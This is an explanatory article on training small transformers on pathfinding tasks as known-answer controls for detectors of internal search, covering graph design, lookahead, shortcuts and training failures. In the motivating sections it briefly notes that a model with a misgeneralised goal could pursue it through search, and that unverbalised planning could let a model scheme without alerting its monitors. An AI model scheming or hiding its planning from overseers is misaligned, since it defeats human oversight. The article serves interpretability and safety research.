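# Small transformers trained on pathfinding as test cases for methods that detect search in neural networks

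## What search detection is and why it needs networks with a known answer

Search detection is the attempt to determine whether a neural network reaches its outputs by search, that is, by working through possible states or routes until it finds one that reaches a goal. The usual alternative is a heuristic, a rule that often gives the right answer without working through the possibilities. A search detector is any procedure used to judge, from a network's behaviour or its internals, which of the two the network uses. AI safety researchers would like to run such detectors on frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, but they can't check the results because nobody has an independent record of the algorithms those models use. One way around this is to test detectors on small transformers that learn to find paths through trees, mazes and graphs. Researchers can take these networks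 apart and, with luck, establish what each one computes, then check a detector's result against that answer.

### Why anyone wants to know

Interest in detecting search comes from a worry about how it generalises. *Searching for Search* (2022), a forum post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a memorised book of chess openings with a much shorter program that finds the same moves by looking at their consequences. The program also works in positions the book doesn't cover. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) write in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that search algorithms improve with the number of plans they can evaluate and, given enough compute, generalise very well to new problems. This is useful if the system has the goal its developers intended, but if training has produced a somewhat different goal, the system can use search to pursue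 that goal just as well, including in situations nobody tested.

Locating the search might also help researchers learn a system's goal, which is otherwise hard to determine. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), a sceptical follow-up to the Conjecture post, suggests that the search process could reveal the goal driving it, and that researchers might even be able to replace that goal without changing the system's abilities. Convincing evidence that a network does not search would also be useful, since such a network probably generalises less well, which would make deception less likely. But the same post argues that many algorithms that qualify as search have no consistent overall objective, so someone could find the search and still not learn the goal. This objection weakens the hope of reading off goals much more than it weakens the worry about generalisation.

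### Graphs, and a search small enough to follow

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way. A path is a chain of edges leading from one vertex to another. A directed acyclic graph is a directed graph in which no path returns to the vertex it started from. Such a graph is a directed rooted tree if every vertex except one, the root, has exactly one incoming edge.

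An example graph has six vertices, A to F, and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and E→F. It is a directed acyclic graph but not a tree, because two edges lead into D. The task is to find a path from A to F. Breadth-first search, the standard textbook method, visits the vertices one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on, recording which vertex led to each new one.

| Round | Vertices whose edges it follows | New vertices, and where they came from |
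|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B (from A), C (from A) |
| 2 | B, C | D (from B), E (from C) |
| 3 | D, E | F (from E) |

In round 2 the edge C→D adds nothing, because D is already on the list. Reading the notes back from F gives E, then C, then A, so the path is A→C→E→F and the correct first move is C.

A cruder rule is to move from A to whichever neighbour has more edges leaving it. C has two and B has one, so this rule also picks C, but without considering F. If B were the goal, the rule would still pick C, from which no path leads to B. On the original problem, both procedures give the same first move, so an observer who sees only that move cannot tell which one produced it.

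### What happens in one pass through a transformer

The transformer is the design behind present-day language models. It takes its input as a row of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in a pathfinding task, the names of vertices. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the whole row through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the row (it might carry the name of the goal to the position where the next move has to come out), and then a small network called an MLP transforms each position separately. Neither one overwrites what was there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

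h′ = h + Attention(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ is what the next layer receives. The numbers inside the network on a particular input are its activations, and one run from the input to the next output token is a forward pass.

This architecture is poorly suited to search. Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers, and *Searching for Search* points out that this puts a hard cap on the number of sequential steps. A layer also cannot call itself, so if an algorithm needs the same subroutine five times in a row, the network has to learn it five times, in five places. A single pass therefore cannot run an open-ended loop like the one in the table.

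However, the cap is looser than one edge per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that performs depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Its lookahead, the number of steps from the start it can examine to tell the right first move from the wrong ones, is 1 + 2^(k−3), or 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can produce this construction, given suitably curated examples with the intermediate steps written out. Depth therefore limits search but doesn't rule it out. Any search a trained transformer performs in one pass will be a truncated variant of the textbook algorithm, and a detector designed to find the textbook algorithm may miss it.

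Models can also search by writing intermediate steps as text and building on them, and anyone can read that text. Detectors are needed for search that happens inside a forward pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why this matters for safety. A model could use planning it never puts into words to scheme without alerting the people or programs monitoring it.

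### Probes, patches and scrubbing

Researchers in this area often use three tools to examine a network's internals. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the network's activations to read off some fact. It multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. For example, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line to predict the word the model would use to end the second.

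Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run on a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

The two tools gave different results on the same models. The probes found rhyme information at the line break in the largest model of each family studied (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). Patching at that spot changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the effect was close to zero at every layer, and both models still relied on the last word of the first line. The patching figures come from five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is rough (interval 48% to 78%), but the contrast between the models is not in doubt. A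 network can contain information it doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen give a simpler example, a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far in advance, even though the model does no planning.

Patching can show that a piece of information affects the output without showing how the network computed it. A network might store "the next move is C" in its activations and act on it, whether it found that move by breadth-first search or by the edge-counting rule.

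Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about how a network computes its output. The researcher first writes down the full hypothesis, specifying which components compute which intermediate quantities and which components do not matter. The method then swaps in activations from other inputs throughout the network at once, wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap is harmless, and measures how much of the performance remains. If a component computes only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be replaceable by its activation on (8, 0, 4). Redwood Research concede that some wrong hypotheses will pass. A more practical limit is that researchers need a hypothesis about the algorithm before they can run the test. This is a reasonable requirement for a small network that solves mazes, but nobody can write down such a hypothesis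 for a frontier model's behaviour in general.

### What counts as search

A search detector also needs a definition of search, and the literature doesn't use a consistent one. Much of the discussion goes back to the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

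Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this covers only one of two things people call optimisation. A selection process can try any candidate, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only the final choice counts. Software that tunes a neural network's weights over many attempts works like this. A control process gets only one attempt, and every action counts. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which adjusts its course from sensor readings and probably never generates alternative flight paths to choose between. A chess program is a controller within the game, because each move is final, but it picks each move by running a selection process internally.

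Demski acknowledged that he had no formal statement of the distinction between selection and control. In the post, he tried several criteria, such as whether feedback is perfect and whether early choices change later ones, and found awkward cases for each. He eventually considered the idea that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. If that were right, it would be a problem for search detection, because a verdict would partly depend on the analyst's choice of viewpoint.

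*Searching for Searching for Search* pushes on the same weak spot. One can describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". And in a network of fixed depth, any open-ended search has to be an approximation that heuristics carry out, so both ends of the spectrum turn into piles of heuristics. The post tries to rescue the concept by breaking search into ten sub-steps:

- generating new options
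- eliminating options
- evaluating, which gives options scores
- comparing, which ranks them without scores
- modifying options
- merging several options into fewer
- splitting options into more
- "thinking", which keeps the options and changes how the process considers the input
- rearranging their order or grouping
- selecting some of them, up to the final choice

Some of these sub-steps overlap. Merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other, so even a complete record of a computation might not show which sub-steps took place.

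The post combines these pieces into a catch-all definition. Search is a process that generates sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), uses them to produce further sets, and stops when it has chosen an action. The post then says of this definition, "The only problem with it is that it's useless." It covers everything anyone would call search, but is too broad to guide a person looking for search in a network. *Searching for Search* described a similar problem with definitions that only require a process to converge on a small target. An image classifier meets such a definition because it narrows a vast range of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer, but hardly anyone who worries about search has that in mind. In 2022 the author fell back on looking for single sub-steps, such as evaluating, because their definitions are tighter. By 2024 even that seemed only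 to reduce the difficulty, and the post suggests that the whole project may not be worth pursuing.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for pathfinding, because the task removes much of the vagueness. The states are vertices, the legal moves are edges, and the goal is a token in the input, so two definitions become concrete enough to apply.

On the narrow definition, a network searches if it represents at least two alternative moves or routes, evaluates them by where they lead, and bases its output on the comparison. This is close to the usage of Taufeeque and colleagues, who distinguish search from having a plan. They studied a network of 1.29 million parameters that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Unlike a transformer, the network is recurrent, so it applies the same layers repeatedly. Probes and interventions gave what they regard as conclusive evidence that the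 network represents a plan that causes its actions, and six extra rounds of computation before the first move let it solve another 4.7% of the levels. But they found no sign that it holds several plans at once or has a way to choose between them, and they could not rule out a multi-step heuristic. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since described the mechanism by which such a network plans.

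Under the broad definition, a network searches if it moves from state to state along the edges of the graph it is given, towards whatever goal the input specifies, even if it does not compare anything.

The six-vertex graph illustrates the difference between the two definitions. Breadth-first search meets both, since it keeps track of the branches through B and C and chooses the one that reaches F. Deleting the edge C→D turns the graph into a tree, where each vertex has at most one incoming edge, so a solver can step back from F to E, C and A without facing a choice. This is search under the wide definition but not the narrow one. The edge-counting rule meets neither definition, because it compares B and C by how many edges they have, regardless of where those edges go. The same positive result from a detector can therefore be correct under one definition and a false alarm under the other,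 so whoever tests the detector has to choose the definition beforehand.

### Detectors without an answer key

Suppose researchers settle on a definition of search, build a detector for it, and get a positive result on a frontier model. They can't check whether the result is correct because they lack ground truth, which here means knowledge of the network's algorithm that doesn't depend on the detector.

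*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies a detection procedure for planning, a close relative of search, to Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. It reports that the model switches between planning and improvisation within a task, sometimes from one token to the next. The model may really work that way, but an unreliable detector would produce the same pattern, and nobody has enough independent knowledge of how Gemma-2-2B works to tell which explanation is right.

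Methods for detecting search are likely to produce both false positives and false negatives. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that other researchers trained on the chess system AlphaZero to read off concepts such as king safety. Such a probe could instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety, and this false positive would look the same as a success. A linear probe can also miss candidate solutions that a network does propose, because it only detects them if they are in a format it can read.

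Researchers can test a search detector the way a medical laboratory tests a new diagnostic, by trying it first on samples whose status is already known. They need positive controls, which are networks known to search, and negative controls, which are networks known not to. A good detector should flag all of the positive controls and none of the negative ones. With enough of both, researchers can count the detector's mistakes.

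Tests with known answers have already exposed failures in interpretability methods elsewhere. *Pando* (2026) fine-tuned 720 language models to follow planted decision rules, which provided a known answer to score methods against. It scored the methods on how well they recovered the rules and predicted the models' behaviour. Most of the methods that use a model's internals failed. Where the models' own explanations were faithful, prompting the models did at least as well as any of those methods.

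Barez and colleagues list toy models with known mechanisms among the ways to build shared benchmarks for interpretability, though they leave open whether explanations of a mechanism have an objective ground truth. For search, the idea goes back to *Searching for Search*, which proposed training transformers on "searchy" data such as mazes or chess games. In 2023, a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, trained small models in the style of GPT-2 to output the shortest path through a maze written as a list of connections. The team considered three possible results, in which the network memorises its mazes, learns heuristics, or learns to search. Any of the three would make a useful control if researchers could establish which one had occurred. The team expected that to be hard, because crude heuristics may be enough to solve a maze.

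## Choosing the pathfinding task and the graphs

Whether a network can solve a pathfinding task with crude heuristics depends on how researchers design the task and choose the graphs. Training favours any rule that lowers the error, so if a simpler rule than search also finds the answer on those graphs, the network will probably learn that rule instead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) lists three conditions a task must meet before success on it counts as evidence of planning. The right decision must depend on vertices several steps away, no local cue or simple heuristic may reveal it, and harder versions must require more steps. The usual pathfinding tasks each rule out some shortcuts, but none meets all three conditions without modification.

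### Trees, stars, mazes and general graphs

A tree is the easiest kind of graph to analyse. Only one path leads from the root to any vertex, so each problem has one right answer. But as *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* points out, this also largely removes the need for search, since each vertex has only one parent and a solver can work back from the goal without making any choices. In random trees, a solver working forward can also favour neighbours with many outgoing edges. These tend to have more descendants, so a randomly placed goal is more likely to be among them.

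The forward rule fails on a star graph. Several chains of equal length, called arms, leave the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them, so the start's neighbours all look alike. With k arms, a guess is right 1/k of the time, and doing reliably better requires information from the far end of an arm. Each arm needs at least three edges. With two, the answer is the vertex listed next to the goal, and Xu and colleagues exclude such graphs because a simple copying mechanism solves them.

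A star is still a tree, though, so stepping back from the goal works there too. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the hard part of the star task is piecing an arm together from scattered edges, and that this isn't really planning. In one experiment, networks had to write out the first and last vertex of every arm before answering. They identified all the first and last vertices, but only 4 of 80 runs solved the task, because the rest never learned which first vertex went with which last one. Matching them only requires following edges, with no choice between paths. So a network that solves stars or trees by stepping back from the goal is a positive control only under the wide definition of search.

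Mazes are graphs laid out on a grid, with cells as vertices and openings as edges. No cell has more than four neighbours, so a solver gains little from counting edges. But if the tokens name cells by row and column, a network can often be right by ignoring the walls and moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the goal. Even with arbitrary names, it can learn where each cell sits if the names stay the same from maze to maze. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) suggests that transformers learn this kind of layout easily. On grid graphs, accuracy at judging whether two vertices are connected approached 100% as the grids grew, which the paper attributes to networks learning the difference between the vectors that represent the two vertices. On graphs made of disconnected chains, the networks did not learn the task.

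General directed graphs can have dead ends, cycles and vertices with several incoming edges. Cycles require a solver to keep track of where it has been, and many researchers leave them out to keep the task simple. Vertices with several incoming edges matter most here, because they make the route back from the goal branch too, so a solver faces choices in both directions. However, vertices now differ in how many edges they have, which makes edge-counting rules useful again unless the researcher controls for them.

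Some researchers ask the network only whether a path exists between two vertices. The network then can't answer by copying a next vertex from the edge list, but it can use a crude shortcut and guess that vertices with many edges are connected to each other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices, with an 8% chance of an edge between any two. The networks got nearly every new graph of the same kind completely right. They got almost none right when the graph was made of two separate chains of ten vertices, or two separate cliques (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other). Every vertex in the two cliques has nine edges, so a network using the shortcut would label every pair connected, including pairs in different cliques.

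The failure came from the training data. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with n layers can handle distances up to 3ⁿ, or nine for two layers, and that too many connected graphs with longer distances push training towards the degree rule. When they removed those graphs from the training set, ordinary two-layer transformers also generalised to the two chains. The choice of training graphs can therefore determine whether the same architecture, trained on the same task, is a negative control or something close to a positive one.

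### In the prompt or in the weights

The researcher can list a new graph in every prompt (an in-context graph) or have the network memorise one fixed graph during training (an in-weights graph). With an in-weights graph, the prompt has no edge list whose order a network could exploit, but another shortcut is available. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks on single star graphs with as many as 50,000 vertices. The networks saw every edge by itself, but complete problems for only some of the arms. They could then name the right first vertex for goals on the other arms, with 100% accuracy in some settings. The vectors for vertices on the same arm had moved close together, so a network could choose the neighbour of the start whose vector was nearest the goal's, without taking a step for every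 edge. A network that does this is a poor positive control even if its accuracy is high.

With a fresh graph in every prompt, and vertex names assigned at random, that shortcut fails, because vertex 17 has different neighbours each time. Memorising whole problems may still be possible if there are few enough of them. For star graphs with D arms of M vertices each (counting the start), and names from a pool of size V, Frydenlund gives the number of possible problems as

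Z = D × V! / (V − D(M−1) − 1)!

Two arms of five vertices use nine names. With a pool of 100 names, the number of possible problems, Z, is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, and a fixed training set of two million examples covers so few of them that networks learn accidental patterns in the set. Frydenlund's 2025 experiments avoid this by generating new examples throughout training and using only as many names as there are vertices. But with nine names Z falls to 725,760, so a run of 100 million examples repeats each problem more than a hundred times on average, usually with the edges in a different order. A filter that removes only exact duplicates of the test set won't remove these repeats. They hardly matter for showing that a network can learn the task, which was the purpose of the experiments, but they do matter for ruling out memorisation, and using larger graphs avoids them.

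### The whole path or only the next vertex

If the network has to write out the whole path, most of the answer is easy to predict. Under teacher forcing, the usual training method, the network receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer as input when it predicts the next one. After the first move, it only has to find the edge that leaves the previous vertex and copy the vertex at the other end. Researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

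The cheat can make results look much better than they are. On a star with two arms of five vertices, counting the start, a network that guesses the first move and looks up the rest gets four of the five vertices right every time and the other one half the time. Its accuracy per vertex is therefore 90% without any search, but its accuracy on whole paths, when it has to build on its own guess, is 50%.

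Asking for only the next vertex blocks the cheat and scores the network only on the decision that needs search, but it doesn't make search easier to learn. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found that networks trained this way on stars with shuffled edges failed in every run, just as they did when trained on whole paths. When the networks wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the start, every run succeeded. In that order, each forward pass only has to look up the vertex one edge away from the previous one, so the success doesn't show whether the network searches internally.

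### How the prompt lists the edges

A typical prompt gives each edge as two vertex names followed by a separator, then names the goal and the start. For the six-vertex graph in the previous section, it might list C E, A B, E F, B D, A C and C D, then the goal F and the start A.

The order of the edges can reveal the answer. Suppose the prompt for a star graph lists each arm from the start outwards, one complete arm after another. The correct first vertex is then always a fixed number of positions before the end of the goal's arm, so the network can find it by counting. In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, six-layer networks failed in all 11 runs when the edges were in random order, whatever the number of arms. When only the order of the arms was random, all 11 runs succeeded with two arms, and about a third succeeded with three. When the question also came before the graph, every run succeeded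 with two to five arms. Frydenlund later pointed out the counting shortcut. Because the networks could have used it instead of searching, these successes are almost useless as positive controls.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order in which a prompt lists the vertices also affects large language models. The models had to follow a single long chain with no branches, and their accuracy dropped quickly as the chains grew. When the prompt listed the vertices in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect.

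Shuffling all the edges blocks the counting shortcut but adds a difficulty unrelated to search. In most language models, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the network has to handle edges that come before the edge they continue as well as edges that come after it. One compromise is to mix the arms together but keep each arm's edges in order. Networks could learn the star task in this format, which means that part of the difficulty comes from the one-way flow of information. In most of their experiments in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead let every position use information from every other.

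Because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, the order of the prompt also affects where search can happen. If the question comes last, the positions that hold the edges have no information about the goal, so any goal-directed computation has to happen at the last few positions. This reduces the number of positions to test for search, and researchers should record the prompt format along with the network.

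### How far ahead a solver has to look

The format says little about how much search a particular problem needs. Saparov and colleagues measure this by the lookahead,

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are paths that leave the start and share no other vertex with P, and the bars count edges. L is the length of the right path or of the longest wrong one, whichever is shorter, because a solver can stop once it has either found the goal or eliminated the alternatives.

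In the six-vertex graph, the path from A to F is A→C→E→F, so |P| = 3. The longest wrong path that doesn't overlap it is A→B→D, which has two edges, so L = min(3, 2) = 2. Two steps are enough because by then a solver has found that B leads only to D, which C also reaches, so C is the right move even though the solver hasn't reached F.

Adding two vertices, G and H, with the edges B→G and G→H creates a wrong path A→B→G→H with three edges, so L = min(3, 3) = 3, and the solver has to go all the way to F. Extending the wrong branch further doesn't change L, because L can't exceed |P|.

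Rameshkumar and colleagues define lookahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the right next vertex. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Lookahead is therefore different from distance. A single chain has a lookahead of 1 however far away the goal is, because the start has only one neighbour.

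Lookahead counts steps and ignores how many choices a solver faces. A star graph with arms ten edges long has a lookahead of 10, but a solver that works backward from the goal never reaches a fork. A high lookahead therefore means that a one-step rule won't work, but not that the solver has to compare alternatives.

### Why ordinary random graphs are too easy

The obvious way to make training graphs is to generate them at random. Saparov and colleagues' "naive" distribution arranges the vertices in a row and gives each new one between one and four parents among the vertices to its left. The number of parents is one with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. All edges run to the right, so the graph has no cycles. The program then picks a start and a goal at random and tries again if no path leads from the start to the goal.

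The number of parents is capped at four because denser graphs have even smaller lookaheads. Even with this cap, most of the problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. After generating ten million graphs of 41 vertices, the team described lookaheads above 6 as possible but "astronomically unlikely". Lookaheads are small because random edges tend to create short routes, and wrong branches soon end or rejoin the right one.

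Existing benchmarks have the same weakness. The hard set of NLGraph, a test of graph reasoning for language models, consists of random graphs with at least N = 26 vertices and an edge probability p of at least 0.3. Rameshkumar and colleagues estimate the average distance between two vertices with the formula

(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2

where γ ≈ 0.577. For N = 26 and p = 0.3 this is 2.68/2.05 + 0.5, or about 1.8. Since the lookahead can't exceed the length of the path, the average lookahead is no higher than that. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% on this set, then fell to zero on graphs that the same team had built with large lookaheads. The 99% was a correct measurement, but of problems that took hardly any search. Real data wouldn't help much either, because, as Huang and colleagues note, examples with very large lookaheads are rare there too.

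### Building a balanced distribution

Saparov and colleagues' alternative is to choose the lookahead first and build the graph around it. They call the result the balanced distribution.

| Step | What it adds | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal chain | A chain of L edges with the start at one end and the goal at the other, with all values of L equally common | Reading the answer off an edge next to the goal, which works when L is 1 or 2 |
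| Decoy branches | One or more other chains from the start, each L or L + 1 edges long | Taking the only way out, or ruling out a branch because it ends early |
| Incoming chain | A chain of random length, possibly zero, leading into the start | Treating the start as the only vertex with no incoming edge |
| Extra vertices | Vertices with up to three parents and three children, attached more often to well-connected vertices | Relying on every vertex having one parent and few edges |
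| Relabelling | Random new names for all the vertices | Inferring a vertex's place in the graph from its number |

Saparov and colleagues name the shortcuts in the last three rows, and the first two follow from how the graphs are constructed. The decoys determine how large a graph has to be. The goal chain and one decoy of equal length share only the start vertex, so a lookahead of L requires at least 2L + 1 vertices. A graph with 41 vertices therefore allows a lookahead of at most 20. Huang and colleagues build their deepest problems the same way, so their largest lookahead, 256, requires 513 vertices.

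The extra vertices probably matter most to anyone who wants a positive control under the narrow definition. Before they are added, no vertex has more than one parent, so there is only one route back from the goal, as in a tree. Afterwards, some vertices have several parents, and a solver working backwards can choose one that doesn't lead to the start. The extra vertices attach preferentially to well-connected ones, so a few vertices end up with many edges while most have few. These hubs needn't lie on the way to the goal.

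The same step can also connect a decoy to the goal chain through an extra vertex, so that two different first moves lead to the goal. In training, Saparov and colleagues pick one of the possible paths at random as the correct answer, but in testing they accept any first move that leads to the goal. A researcher who needs exact lookaheads should recompute L on the finished graph, because it may differ from the value used to build the graph.

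### Training on one distribution and testing on another

Saparov and colleagues trained copies of one small six-layer transformer on the naive, star and balanced distributions to find out how much the choice of graphs matters. They trained each copy on 883 million examples, then tested it on all three distributions at each possible lookahead.

The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including some, such as 5, that occurred in its training data but too rarely for it to learn them. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones, probably because a star never has a vertex with two incoming edges. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

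Frydenlund offers another explanation for why balanced training works. Its problems range from short to long lookaheads, so a network can learn the short ones first and build on them, and this mixture may matter more than removing shortcuts. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about an implicit curriculum. In the cross-test, the stars also came in a uniform mixture of lengths, but the network trained on them still did worse on naive graphs. This is some evidence that such a mixture isn't enough for search in general graphs, though it may help a network learn to search at all.

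The team also trained a network on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12. It generalised to lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no further. This rules out a simple table of memorised cases, but an unrestricted search algorithm would have kept working at larger lookaheads. The cut-off doesn't show that the network used a heuristic, because a fixed number of layers limits any search within one pass and training never required a lookahead beyond 12. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find out which algorithm it learned.

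Frydenlund notes that the published accuracies come from the best model, not an average over all runs, and many runs on graphs of this size never learn the task. A researcher who wants a positive control may therefore have to train several networks and keep one that works.

### A checklist for new tasks

These checks can show that a task allows a shortcut. Networks trained on a task that passes them all are reasonable candidates for positive controls, though they may still have learned a shortcut that nobody thought of.

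- Compute the lookahead of every finished graph and report accuracy separately for each value. Otherwise one-step problems can dominate the average.
- Write the likely heuristics as short programs and run them on the test set. They should include picking the neighbour with the most edges, moving towards the goal on a grid, and counting back from the goal in the prompt. If any of them does well above chance, the task doesn't force search.
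- Step back from the goal and count the forks. If there are none, success can only support a claim of search in the wide sense.
- Rename the vertices and reshuffle the edges of a graph the network has solved. It should still choose the same move under its new name, or another that also leads to the goal.
- Score the first move separately, and compare it with a random choice among the start's neighbours.
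- Test on graphs from a different generator, including some on which the most tempting heuristic gives the wrong answer, as the two cliques do for the degree rule.

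## Training the network, and where it fails to learn general search

A task that rules out every known shortcut may still not produce a positive control, because the network may not learn the task at all. The best-known example is the star graph, on which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks to write out the path to the goal. The networks did no better than choosing an arm at random. Part of the reason is that the Clever Hans cheat, copying each vertex from the edge list, uses up most of the training signal as well as inflating scores.

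### Why only one token teaches planning

Suppose the start is vertex 7, the two arms are 7→3→9→1→4 and 7→8→2→6→5, and the goal is 4. The correct answer is then 7, 3, 9, 1, 4. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss

ℒ = −Σᵢ ln p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

which adds up, over the tokens rᵢ of the answer, a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. Under teacher forcing, the earlier tokens are always the correct ones.

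| Next token | Answer so far | How the network can get it right | Loss once it can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | nothing | Copy the start from the prompt | about 0 |
| 3 | 7 | Find out which arm ends at 4 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 9 | 7, 3 | Copy from the edge 3→9 | about 0 |
| 1 | 7, 3, 9 | Copy from the edge 9→1 | about 0 |
| 4 | 7, 3, 9, 1 | Copy from the edge 1→4, or copy the goal | about 0 |

Copying is simple, so the network learns it early. After that, all the loss comes from predicting vertex 3. The tokens 9, 1 and 4 give the route back from the goal, and learning to predict them could have helped the network learn to trace it. Because the network already predicts them correctly by copying, they provide no further correction. When it generates a path by itself, it picks 3 or 8 at random and follows that arm to the end, so half of its paths are right.

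Bachmann and Nagarajan ran this experiment with a small 12-layer transformer, OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 stars. The three models got between 48.5% and 49.8% of the paths right on new stars with two arms of five vertices, and about 20% on stars with five arms. To check that the models were copying, the researchers filled in a random neighbour of the start as the first move. The models followed that arm to its end in at least 97.6% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

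This failure is different from the more familiar problem of a language model's small errors adding up. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong will make at least one mistake in about 87% of 200-token answers, but a program that checks the answers and makes the model retry could still get a good plan from it. On the star graph, the model never learned which first move is right, so there is no plan for such a program to recover.

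To predict the one remaining token, 3, the network has to step back from 4 to 1, from 1 to 9 and from 9 to 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is hard to learn because training gives no credit for getting only some of the steps right. Suppose there are ten candidate operations for each step, such as "find this vertex in the edge list and take the token k places before it". Three steps then allow 10³ combinations, and any combination with a wrong step gives an answer no better than a guess. In general, l steps with |C| candidates each allow |C|ˡ combinations, and no gradual improvement leads to the right one.

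The paper acknowledges a weak point in this argument. Every step on a star is the same operation, so a network that tended to reuse one operation would have only ten possibilities to try. But a transformer has separate weights in each layer, and nothing in the architecture pushes it to repeat an operation across layers. Frydenlund suggested in 2024 that the task is difficult because the answer depends so heavily on a single token, the goal. The star task can encode parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), which transformers are notoriously bad at learning. Frydenlund's later experiments gave this idea little support, though, and why the task is difficult is still an open question.

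Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first vertex, so that it could not use the cheat. With two arms it scored 50.2%, about the same as guessing. The first vertex is therefore hard to learn even without the cheat. The cheat hinders learning by making the rest of the path useless for training, which has the same effect as deleting it.

### Predicting more than the next token

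The later vertices may contain useful information, so one remedy is to make the network predict them without copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan's "teacherless training" replaces the correct earlier part of the answer with dummy tokens, so the network has to work out every vertex from the prompt. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large solved 99.9% of the stars with two arms and 97.8% of those with ten, but it failed when the arms had 20 vertices. It learned the vertices nearest the goal first and worked back towards the start. The small transformer solved only the easiest stars and Mamba solved none, because in most cases they couldn't fit even the training examples.

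Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, use a milder change. The network still sees the correct earlier tokens, but it has k output heads and predicts the next k tokens at once. With T tokens in the sequence, the loss is

ℒₖ = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where m runs from 1 to k and pₘ is the prediction of head m. Setting k = 1 gives ordinary next-token training. In the example above, with k = 2, the second head has to predict 9 when the network has seen only the 7, so it can't copy from the edge 3→9 without first working out the 3.

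On star graphs with two arms of five vertices, training a network of 16 million parameters to predict two tokens was enough for it to reach 100% accuracy with 0.5 million examples. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy for every amount of data the team tried. At test time, the team used only the first head and generated one token at a time, so the improvement comes from what the network learned rather than how it generated answers.

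The team then asked whether multi-token prediction helps only because it blocks the cheat. They built a binary tree in which the path forks at every intermediate vertex, so the previous vertex no longer determines the next one. Next-token training began to work on this tree and improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce, so the team concluded that blocking the cheat can't be the only reason it helps.

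Their theoretical explanation is that the second head gives the first layer its own training signal. They prove that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the first layer learns to attend to the goal and the second layer then finds the vertex before it. The proof covers only stars with two-edge arms, so it explains how a network learns one backward step but not the several consecutive steps that a longer trace needs. However, they found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer network on stars with five arms of five vertices, which makes it plausible that the mechanism extends to longer traces.

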